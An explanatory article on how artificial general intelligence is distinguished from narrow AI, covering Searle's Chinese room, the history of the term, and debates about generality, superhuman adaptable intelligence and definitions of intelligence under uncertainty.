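# Artificial general intelligence and narrow AI: how the distinction is defined, and how it is used in forecasts and policy

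## What narrow, general, weak and strong AI mean

Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, and its builders have to redesign or retrain it before it can do others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is competent across a wide range of tasks, usually in comparison with a human. Whether any existing system is general depends on how wide the range and how high the standard must be, and researchers disagree about both. "Weak AI" and "strong AI" are often used to mean narrow and general AI, although the philosopher John Searle introduced the terms in 1980 for a dispute over whether running a computer program can amount to having a mind.

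### Breadth and skill

A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it does almost nothing else. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was an early language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. It could translate, summarize, write news stories and do sums, but mostly badly. Comparing these two machines usefully requires two scales rather than a single scale of intelligence. *Generality* is the breadth of tasks or environments in which a system is competent. *Performance level* is how well it does any one of them, and researchers usually state it as the share of humans that the system matches or beats.

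The usual wording comes from Levels of AGI, a framework that Google DeepMind presented in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definitions of performance as "how it compares to human-level performance for a given task" and generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". A high place on one scale implies nothing about the other. But a system's measured generality depends on the threshold chosen, since fewer tasks meet a higher one. GPT-2 was broad if the threshold was a recognisable attempt at a task, but had hardly any breadth if it was the work of a competent professional.

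With a pass mark in place, the framework sorts familiar systems fairly intuitively. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that it classes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The much broader systems of about 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI", a grade below "Competent". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the same 2025 paper, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, criticizes the framework for grading performance finely but giving generality only two values, narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, set by the number and variety of tasks a system masters. The criticism is fair. "Narrow" and "general" work better as the two ends of a scale, because a program that plays chess, Go and shogi is broader than one that plays only chess, though neither would normally be called general.

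Researchers also disagree about what counts as breadth. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, called such models narrow in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He accepted that they covered more ground than any individual human mind, but objected that all of it lay within what people had already put on the internet. He considered a system general if it could apply what it had learned to situations qualitatively unlike those it had seen, without a person reprogramming it. The models have changed a great deal since, but no new model would settle the disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were counting tasks, while Goertzel was asking about transfer to new ones.

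Some formal measures of intelligence don't use a fixed list of tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *universal intelligence* adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. François Chollet's *skill-acquisition efficiency* measures how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

"Human level" is a point on the performance scale that depends on which humans are used for comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Levels of AGI compares systems with skilled adults. A system could draft contracts better than the median adult in the first group but worse than nearly every lawyer, which would put it above human level on one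 baseline and below it on the other. Goertzel dislikes the phrase because ordinary software already beats everyone at multiplication, so a machine that matched people at everything would be vastly superhuman at many things, and "human-level" would be an odd name for it. Goertzel prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as good as people in each major respect.

The result also depends on what the tester counts as part of the system. A language model that is bad at long multiplication becomes good at it when connected to a calculator. Researchers call the software around a model, such as its tools, memory and prompts, a *harness*. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together, since that is what people will use. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

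"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks an AI system can do, while "below" and "above human level" describe how well it does them. Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI concerns whether a machine that can do these tasks has a mind.

### Searle and the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave the name "weak" or "cautious" AI to the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more rigorously. He did not object to this view. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. Searle's terms therefore refer to claims about computers and programs, and a person could make either claim about the same software.

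The paper was a response to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which used stored background information about restaurants to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer, as a person would, that he did not. Supporters of strong AI held that the machine understood the story.

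Searle replied by imagining himself doing the computer's job by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. He is given a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they identify symbols purely by shape. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the English rules the program. They call the symbols he hands back answers. With practice he becomes so quick at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, in the ordinary way. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he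 understands only the English.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.

It follows that strong AI is false. The argument's form is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that a term changes meaning from one premise to the other. Critics most often point to the word "system", because the first premise is about whatever runs the program and the second is about Searle.

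The systems reply is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, much like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole, which includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The man is then the entire system, but he still does not know that any of the symbols refers to a hamburger. Searle argued that if the man understands nothing, neither does the system, because there is nothing in it that is not in him.

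That answers anyone who thought the understanding was in the written materials. It is less convincing against a critic who says that the man now contains two minds. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block both argued roughly this. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares their view to multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head, and the English speaker unaware of what the Chinese speaker knows. Jack Copeland similarly objected that part of a person can do things the person cannot, as when some module in the brain solves the equations needed to catch a cricket ball.

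Searle anticipated a version of this. In his view, the supposed Chinese speaker inside him knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", and the only reason to believe in such a speaker is that the answers are correct. He argued that if taking in inputs, running a program and giving outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since at some level of description it also processes information. Searle thought fluent answers plainly stop being evidence of understanding once we know that a formal program produced them. Many of his critics disagreed, and the argument has gone on for more than forty years.

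Language models have reopened the debate over Searle's Chinese room argument on new grounds. Brinz (2025) notes in *The Flashcard Sorter* that Searle tailored the room to old-fashioned programs, which follow written rules for symbols, whereas language models operate on vectors (lists of numbers) and learn how to get from inputs to outputs. Searle would probably not have been persuaded. He meant the argument to cover any formal program, and he had already considered one that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man carrying out that simulation by opening and closing valves on a huge set of water pipes, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

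The outcome of this debate doesn't matter, though, to anyone who wants to know what an AI system can do. Searle grants from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, then argues that they come without understanding. He says the computer understands what an adding machine understands, "exactly nothing". He also discusses a robot that behaves like a human over a large range of situations. He says people would naturally credit it with a mind, but should stop once they learn that it is running a formal program. Such a robot would pass most tests for AGI, and Searle would still deny that its program gave it a mind.

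People can also make strong AI claims about narrow systems. Schank's program was very narrow, able to answer a few questions about stories set in a restaurant, but the claim that it understood those stories was a strong AI claim. Predicting AGI by some date does not imply that a computer will understand anything, so the Chinese room argument does not rebut such a forecast. Searle accepted that machines can think. He wrote that brains are machines and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He objected to the idea that a program is sufficient by itself for thinking.

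### How the words moved

Searle's terms were seventeen years old when a different phrase appeared in an unlikely place. Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997, warned that molecular manufacturing and "artificial general intelligence" could set off an uncontrollable arms race. By this Mark Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be necessary. *Nanotechnology and International Security* adds that such systems "do not have to be 'conscious'". What mattered to Gubrud was whether they could replace people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle. So the earliest known use of the term set Searle's question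 aside in so many words. (Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more like a general theory of intelligence than it was.)

Hardly anyone in AI noticed Gubrud's paper. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and agree that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book and a conference series that followed it spread the term, with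 "narrow AI" as its opposite. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, it caught on with computer scientists who were frustrated by what they saw as the narrowing of their field.

The book's definition differs from Gubrud's in ways that still cause problems. In the wording that Burnell and colleagues quote, a system has to handle many kinds of complex problem in many settings, and to learn to deal with new ones that it knew nothing about when its makers built it. The definition contains no comparison with humans. It also requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", which partly reopens Searle's question, at least for a reader who takes "understanding" to mean more than useful information about oneself.

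Meanwhile the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing. In a *Forbes* essay of August 2005, quoted at length in Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005), he defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) defines strong AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". Kurzweil had taken the word "strong" from Searle but used it to describe the scope of a machine's intelligence rather than whether it has a mind. His definition of narrow AI also requires a machine to match or exceed humans at its task, which excludes a chess program that plays badly. The term no longer carries that requirement.

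Goertzel had two objections to this usage. First, it implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed rude and also inaccurate, since Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, was "a rather strong chess player". Second, "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel's summary of that meaning is slightly inaccurate. It describes strong AI as the hypothesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one, whereas Searle was criticizing the claim that the right program is enough to make a mind.

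Writers still mix these meanings. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, uses the phrase "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" and, in the next sentence, "AGI (strong AI)". It defines the first as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, which leaves no word for a machine that is broad but only as good as people. Readers have to work out from the context whether "strong AI" refers to scope, skill or minds. Scope is the best first guess for texts outside philosophy written since about 2005.

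### Where the neighbouring terms fall

Several other terms turn up in surveys, laws and arguments about risk. The two scales separate most of them.

| Term | Generality | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or a small family | Any, including superhuman |
| General-purpose AI model (EU AI Act) | Many distinct tasks | Competent; human level not necessary |
| AGI | Wide, but definitions differ | Usually some human benchmark |
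| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| Superintelligence (research usage) | Nearly every field | Far above the best humans |
| Transformative AI | Unspecified | Unspecified |

Most expert surveys ask about HLMI. The wording here comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which also require the machines to work unaided. HLMI is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes price. Many researchers would call a machine AGI if it matched people at everything but cost ten times their wages, yet it would not be HLMI. Because definitions differ in this way, forecasters write *resolution criteria*, the conditions that decide whether a predicted event has happened.

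The EU's "general-purpose" category is far less demanding. A model can fall under it while failing at most of what a skilled adult does, so a general-purpose model is not necessarily AGI.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, as AI that brings a change as large as the industrial revolution, so it has no fixed place in the table. A narrow system that only designed extremely cheap sources of energy could in principle qualify. A general system would not qualify if it were too expensive for anyone to run.

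The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), who defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. This sets both scales near their maximum but doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, and Bostrom allowed for a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. The term now has to be read separately in American official documents, because since September 2026 the US executive branch has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind, including spam filters.

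## Deciding whether general AI is the right target

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they are trying to build AGI, and researchers survey experts about when something like it will arrive. The founders of AI research had much the same aim in the 1950s, but most of their successors set it aside because narrow programs worked better. Interest in it revived after general methods began to beat specialised ones at the tasks the specialised ones were built for, though some prominent researchers still think it is the wrong aim.

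### The founders' aim and the turn to narrow programs

In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The four wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in two months. Claude Shannon, one of the four, was more cautious in his own part of the proposal. He wrote that a machine or animal "can only adapt to or operate in a limited class of environments", and planned to start with very simple ones.

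Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the most literal attempt at generality in the late 1950s with their General Problem Solver. They kept its method separate from its knowledge of any particular problem. A user described a starting position, a goal and the permitted moves. The program compared its current position with the goal, found a difference and looked for a move that would reduce it. If that move wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new, smaller goal. The same procedure could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. But a person had to translate each problem into the right form, and problems much bigger than a puzzle had far too many sequences of moves to search. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell turned increasingly to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept his early programs from being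 general.

DENDRAL, a chemistry program from Stanford, showed how much generality could slow a program down. It worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into under an electron beam. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1970) describes a design that could attempt any problem within a large part of organic chemistry. One component listed every plausible arrangement of the atoms, and another predicted each arrangement's spectrum so that the program could rank the candidates by how well they fitted the data. The first component produced too many candidates, and the second took too long to test them. The team then tried applying the full theory of mass spectrometry to each half-built molecule. This was also too slow, and the theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule, whereas the program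 built its candidates from the middle outwards.

Rules written for particular chemical families worked much better, because they excluded most structures before the search began. For the organic amines, Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that specialised methods were up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones. DENDRAL reached expert level on a few families, even by the standard of the best chemists, but stayed at novice level or below on most of chemistry. Feigenbaum and colleagues quote Newell's 1969 remark on the "inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". A specialised method can exploit each extra condition in a problem.

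During the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers built "expert systems" by writing down specialists' knowledge as rules, one domain at a time. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), who built one such system, recall in *DENDRAL* that they still hoped to reach generality by automating the acquisition of specialised knowledge. McCarthy wanted a more direct approach. In a 1971 lecture draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he called for a "general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human".

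McCarthy later used MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, to explain what expert systems lacked. When doctors used it as intended, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) points out that when told a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. MYCIN had data about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but no concept of death. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually didn't detect when a case fell outside it.

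This is still a good argument for breadth. MYCIN made a serious mistake in choosing an antibiotic for a bacterial infection, a seemingly narrow task, because it lacked knowledge that any adult has.

### How the aim came back

A small community of researchers concluded that narrow programs would never add up to a general one. Goertzel calls this the "core AGI hypothesis", the idea that creating a system with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from creating a narrower one. Most attendees of the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, worked from some version of it. If the hypothesis is right, a laboratory that wants AGI has to aim for it from the start. But the community had few practical results, and Goertzel himself says that until very recently every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow.

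Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, helped bring the community's ambition into industry when he founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In one of DeepMind's first famous results, a single learning algorithm learned to play dozens of Atari video games well from the screen and the score, although the researchers trained a separate network for each game. OpenAI, founded in 2015, included AGI in its 2018 charter and defined it in terms of economically valuable work.

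In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave the best-known technical argument for general methods in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers, he wrote, like to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but the gains level off. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake the hand-built ones. His examples included chess, where Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

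Newell's inverse relationship can still hold for a fixed amount of computation. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a method that is 30,000 times slower reaches its rival's original speed after about fifteen doublings, or thirty years. That estimate is optimistic, because the number of candidates in a search like DENDRAL's grows so fast with the size of the molecule that cheaper hardware alone can't keep up. Learning was needed too, since a program that learns from data can find its own shortcuts.

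However, Sutton's argument supports general *methods*, which can produce very narrow systems, such as those Atari networks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson as a claim about methods. They expect builders to need less and less knowledge of proteins to make a system that predicts how proteins fold, but they expect such a system to still do better if it works only on proteins.

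The case for general *systems* rests more on language models. Until about 2018, a company that wanted software to translate, summarise and sort complaints would usually train a separate model for each job on labelled examples. GPT-2 was a single model that attempted several such jobs. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description and a few examples typed into its prompt. It matched or beat purpose-built systems on some tests and trailed them on others. One expensive round of training could now serve thousands of uses. This also weakened the assumption that a more general system must be worse at each task, since a model trained on a wide range of text needs fewer examples to learn a job such as sorting complaints.

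Breadth doesn't always help. Goldfeder and colleagues point to "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a model's capacity and learning one makes the model worse at others. They also note that some large models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, which they take as a sign that breadth depends on specialisation inside the model. That may well be true, but a customer who buys such a model still gets one system that does many things.

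### Are people general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people feel general but are specialised. He says they are terrible at chess compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves. He also says that computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

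Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because the brain is approximately a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory). He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

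LeCun, Goldfeder and their co-authors answered in their February 2026 paper. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Neither standard is much use for choosing a target. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, so being one can't be what makes a brain general. The ability to learn is a better candidate, but then it matters a great deal how much time and data the learning takes, and Hassabis sets that aside by saying "in theory". LeCun's standard is too strict. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup>, or about 10<sup>308</sup>, rules that give a yes or no answer for each setting. Nearly all of these rules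 are arbitrary lists with no pattern to learn, and nobody is worse off for being unable to master them.

The same difficulty affects the paper's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best on every problem. The theorem gives patternless problems the same weight as all the others. Problems that people care about have a lot of structure in common, so the theorem doesn't prevent one method from doing well on most of them. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is a sound objection to any definition that requires competence at everything computable. But most definitions of AGI require much less. Goertzel wrote in 2023 that AGI researchers broadly accept that no real system, human or artificial, has unlimited generality, and Shannon had made a similar point before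 the field existed.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reject several definitions as inconsistent because these call the human range of abilities "general". (They list OpenAI's definition twice in their table, credited to different sources, and fault it first as inconsistent and then as impossible to assess.) They expect the objection that this is just semantics, and reply that semantics matter when a whole field is naming its goal. They reasonably worry that people who think humans are general may try to copy humans, and so overlook useful work that humans do badly, such as statistics with thousands of variables.

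They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) as a replacement. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how quickly the system learns new tasks. They say this is closest to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, but doesn't require comparing machines with people as his does.

SAI is at least as ambitious a goal as AGI, because it covers every human task, to a superhuman standard, as well as tasks humans don't do. It is easier only in that the system must be able to learn each task but need not be good at all of them at once. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined and say that others can define it. A tester measuring the speed of learning still has to decide which tasks to include, and the same decision makes AGI hard to define.

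Their best evidence is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. LeCun likewise said in a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentioned a hope for more generic ones. AlphaFold shows that a narrow target can be the right one. But DeepMind's declared goal is AGI, so a laboratory can evidently pursue both.

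Goldfeder and colleagues also object that the errors of today's language models compound. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, the chance that *n* steps all go right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1% error rate, that is 37% for a hundred steps and less than 1% for five hundred. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that one mistake ruins the whole result, so it does not describe a model that runs its own code and fixes it when it fails.

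Hassabis and LeCun agreed on more than their quarrel over terminology suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" AGI. LeCun told an audience at Columbia Engineering that he hated the term AGI but believed human-level machine intelligence was possible and desirable. Their dispute over what to call such machines is not much help in deciding whether to pursue them.

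### Many goals or one

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors object to having a single goal at all. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they argue that the term makes people think they agree when they don't, and lets researchers put off decisions they ought to make early. They call the second problem "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that programmers have to fix later. They find at least eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on material absent from training. A team that promises "generality" without choosing among these has not decided what to build or how to test it. Some critics they cite add that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system advertised for every environment has no standard conditions to test under.

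Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that incentives and luck can set a field's goals without good reasons. Researchers chase high benchmark scores because they bring money and prestige, even when the scores poorly predict how a system will perform in use. AGI also has commercial appeal. The journalist Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, called it the big AI companies' biggest sales pitch. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend naming specific goals, pursuing many of them by many routes, and giving other disciplines and the people affected a say in the choice. They would also spread computing power more evenly among approaches.

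The obvious reply is to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework with bringing disagreements into the open, and admit they can't rule out that such efforts will succeed. But they think the term has too many cultural associations for a careful definition to override. They also think people want AGI as a goal largely because it would provide a single unifying vision, and they oppose having one.

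Their criticism of vague goals is convincing, but they don't show how much harm the goal of AGI in particular has done. Many of their examples of bad science, such as weak hypotheses and benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to, come from ordinary machine learning and would exist without that goal. They also say little about the drawbacks of spreading computing power across many projects. If Sutton is right, some results appear only when one project gets a great deal of it. They offer "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a unifying goal in case the field insists on having one, but this is vaguer than AGI.

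### Choosing a target

Whether AGI is the right target depends on whether the purpose requires breadth or just one particular ability. A drug company that needs protein structures can make accurate structure prediction its target. A forecaster worried that AI will speed up its own development needs to know when AI will be able to do AI research, which a system could manage while being very bad at unrelated work such as plumbing. Breadth matters more when nobody can list the tasks in advance, or when avoiding mistakes in one area requires knowledge from another. Some writers on risk focus on general systems for reasons like these.

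A health service that wants a program like MYCIN could buy a narrow one for a hospital, where the doctor knows that a cholera patient needs fluids urgently and will look elsewhere for how to give them. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well, but only if its user had common sense and understood its limits. In a village clinic with no doctor, the same program could kill someone. The clinic needs a much broader program, or at least one that reliably recognises an unfamiliar case and refers the patient elsewhere.

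Even the clinic doesn't need AGI, only a system that covers the illnesses and emergencies it is likely to see. The buyer can list these and test for them. The buyer should also decide whether the system must handle all of them on the first day or may learn some later. MYCIN's makers finished it before doctors understood Legionnaires' disease, and it answered the name of any new bacterium with "unrecognized response". A program that could learn about a new disease in an afternoon would have been more useful than one that started out knowing a few more existing diseases.

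## Defining general intelligence as learning and reaching goals under uncertainty

MYCIN prescribed antibiotics about as well as specialists, but it could not learn about a bacterium that its makers had left out. Whether that made it unintelligent depends on which of two technical traditions one follows. One defines intelligence as adaptation, meaning how well a system copes when it lacks the knowledge or time a problem calls for. The other defines it as success in reaching goals across many environments. The two overlap, since a system that can't learn won't reach many goals in unfamiliar environments. But they disagree about whether the resources a system uses matter, and about whether a machine that already has all the knowledge it needs counts as intelligent.

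### Adaptation

For Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, intelligence is a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings while it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) breaks this insufficiency into three conditions. The system is finite, so it has limited memory and processing time. It is open, so it may meet data and tasks of kinds nobody foresaw. And it works in real time, so problems may arrive before it is ready. By this definition, a program that solves a small puzzle by checking every possible answer isn't using intelligence, however hard people find the puzzle, because it has all the knowledge and time it needs.

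In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang uses "skill" for the ability to solve particular problems and "intelligence" for a system's general ability to acquire skills. Everyday language mixes the two up because they usually go together in people, though they often don't in computers. Wang points out that researchers who study animal behaviour similarly distinguish inherited instinct from intelligence, which lets an animal learn from its own experience. He also considers how to recognise intelligence in an alien. Since its skills might be nothing like ours, the sensible test would be whether it could adapt to a new environment.

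Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Wang's definition risks leaving out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks what it needs. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a record of their own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does one impressive thing but copes badly with everything else, like a composer of brilliant symphonies who can't reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin want success at complex tasks to count towards intelligence as well.

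Wang can answer the bee example, because he counts whatever part of its navigation the bee inherits as instinct. The composer is a harder case, since composing takes years of learning. A definition under which the composer scores low may still measure something useful, but few people would call what it measures intelligence.

Peter Voss, who wrote a chapter for the book that spread the term AGI, described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything (in principle)". *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) adds that the learning must be autonomous, goal-directed and highly adaptive. An autonomous system explores and picks out what matters itself, without relying on a person to choose and format its data. Voss thought that in much of the AI of the time, the programmers supplied this part of the intelligence. He didn't require human-level ability, and placed generality on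 a continuum from fixed responses, through what a dog can learn, to human learning. His own project aimed at roughly the animal level. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which Voss co-wrote, sets the stricter standard of general cognitive capabilities "typical for humans".

Voss's definition includes the words "in principle" and sets no limit on how slowly a system may learn or how many resources it may use. A system that could learn to land a plane after ten million crashes can learn to do so in principle. Voss did recognize a trade-off between generality and performance on a single task. He wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

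In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett follows Wang in treating intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and he counts both the data and the energy a system uses while adapting. He defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to prioritise, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

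This target is more concrete than learning anything in principle, and it can be tested, but it brings back the comparison with humans that Bennett had criticised as anthropocentric and hard to quantify. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes systems that generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, and revise their theories with varying degrees of autonomy. It rates human scientists as still superior in flexibility, in tacit understanding of experiments and in spotting questions that are important rather than merely tractable. Spotting important questions is close to what Bennett means by prioritising, so on this evidence current AI scientists fall short of his standard.

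Bennett also proposes that one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more. This criterion is hard to dispute but doesn't settle many comparisons. For example, a chess program and a language model that plays weak chess can each do something the other can't, so neither counts as more adaptable, and ranking them requires a judgment about how much weight to give chess.

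### Known and unknown odds

The other tradition starts from the rational agent of economics and statistics. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome would be. For each available action, it multiplies every outcome's utility by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one.

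An agent can directly calculate which action has the highest expected reward only if it knows the probabilities. Economists call this situation *risk*, and they call it *uncertainty* (or ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty) when the probabilities are unknown. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game that can show the difference. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, two heads a quarter of the time, and no heads a quarter of the time. The player should always guess one, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so the player should guess two. In both cases the player faces only risk, because they know the odds.

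Now suppose the player doesn't know whether the coins are fair or biased in this way, and initially gives the bias a 20% chance. Guessing one is still better. If the first round comes up two heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of bias to 39%, not quite enough to change the guess. If the second round does the same, the probability reaches 62% and the player should switch to guessing two. After a few dozen rounds, the player will almost certainly have learned whether the coins are biased, and will again face ordinary risk, with known odds.

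The 20% was arbitrary, though, and a player might reasonably refuse to name any figure. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski set out two rules that don't need one. *Maximin* picks the action whose worst case is best. Guessing one wins at least 32% of the time whether the coins are fair or biased, while guessing two might win only 25%, so maximin says to guess one. *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest. Guessing one could fall short by 32 percentage points (if the coins are biased) and guessing two by 25 (if they are fair), so this rule says to guess two. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory doesn't make either rule, or expected utility, more intelligent than the others. They suggest that intelligence lies in drawing up a realistic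 list of possibilities, one that doesn't rule out things that might be true or ignore what is known. They admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligent" to "realistic".

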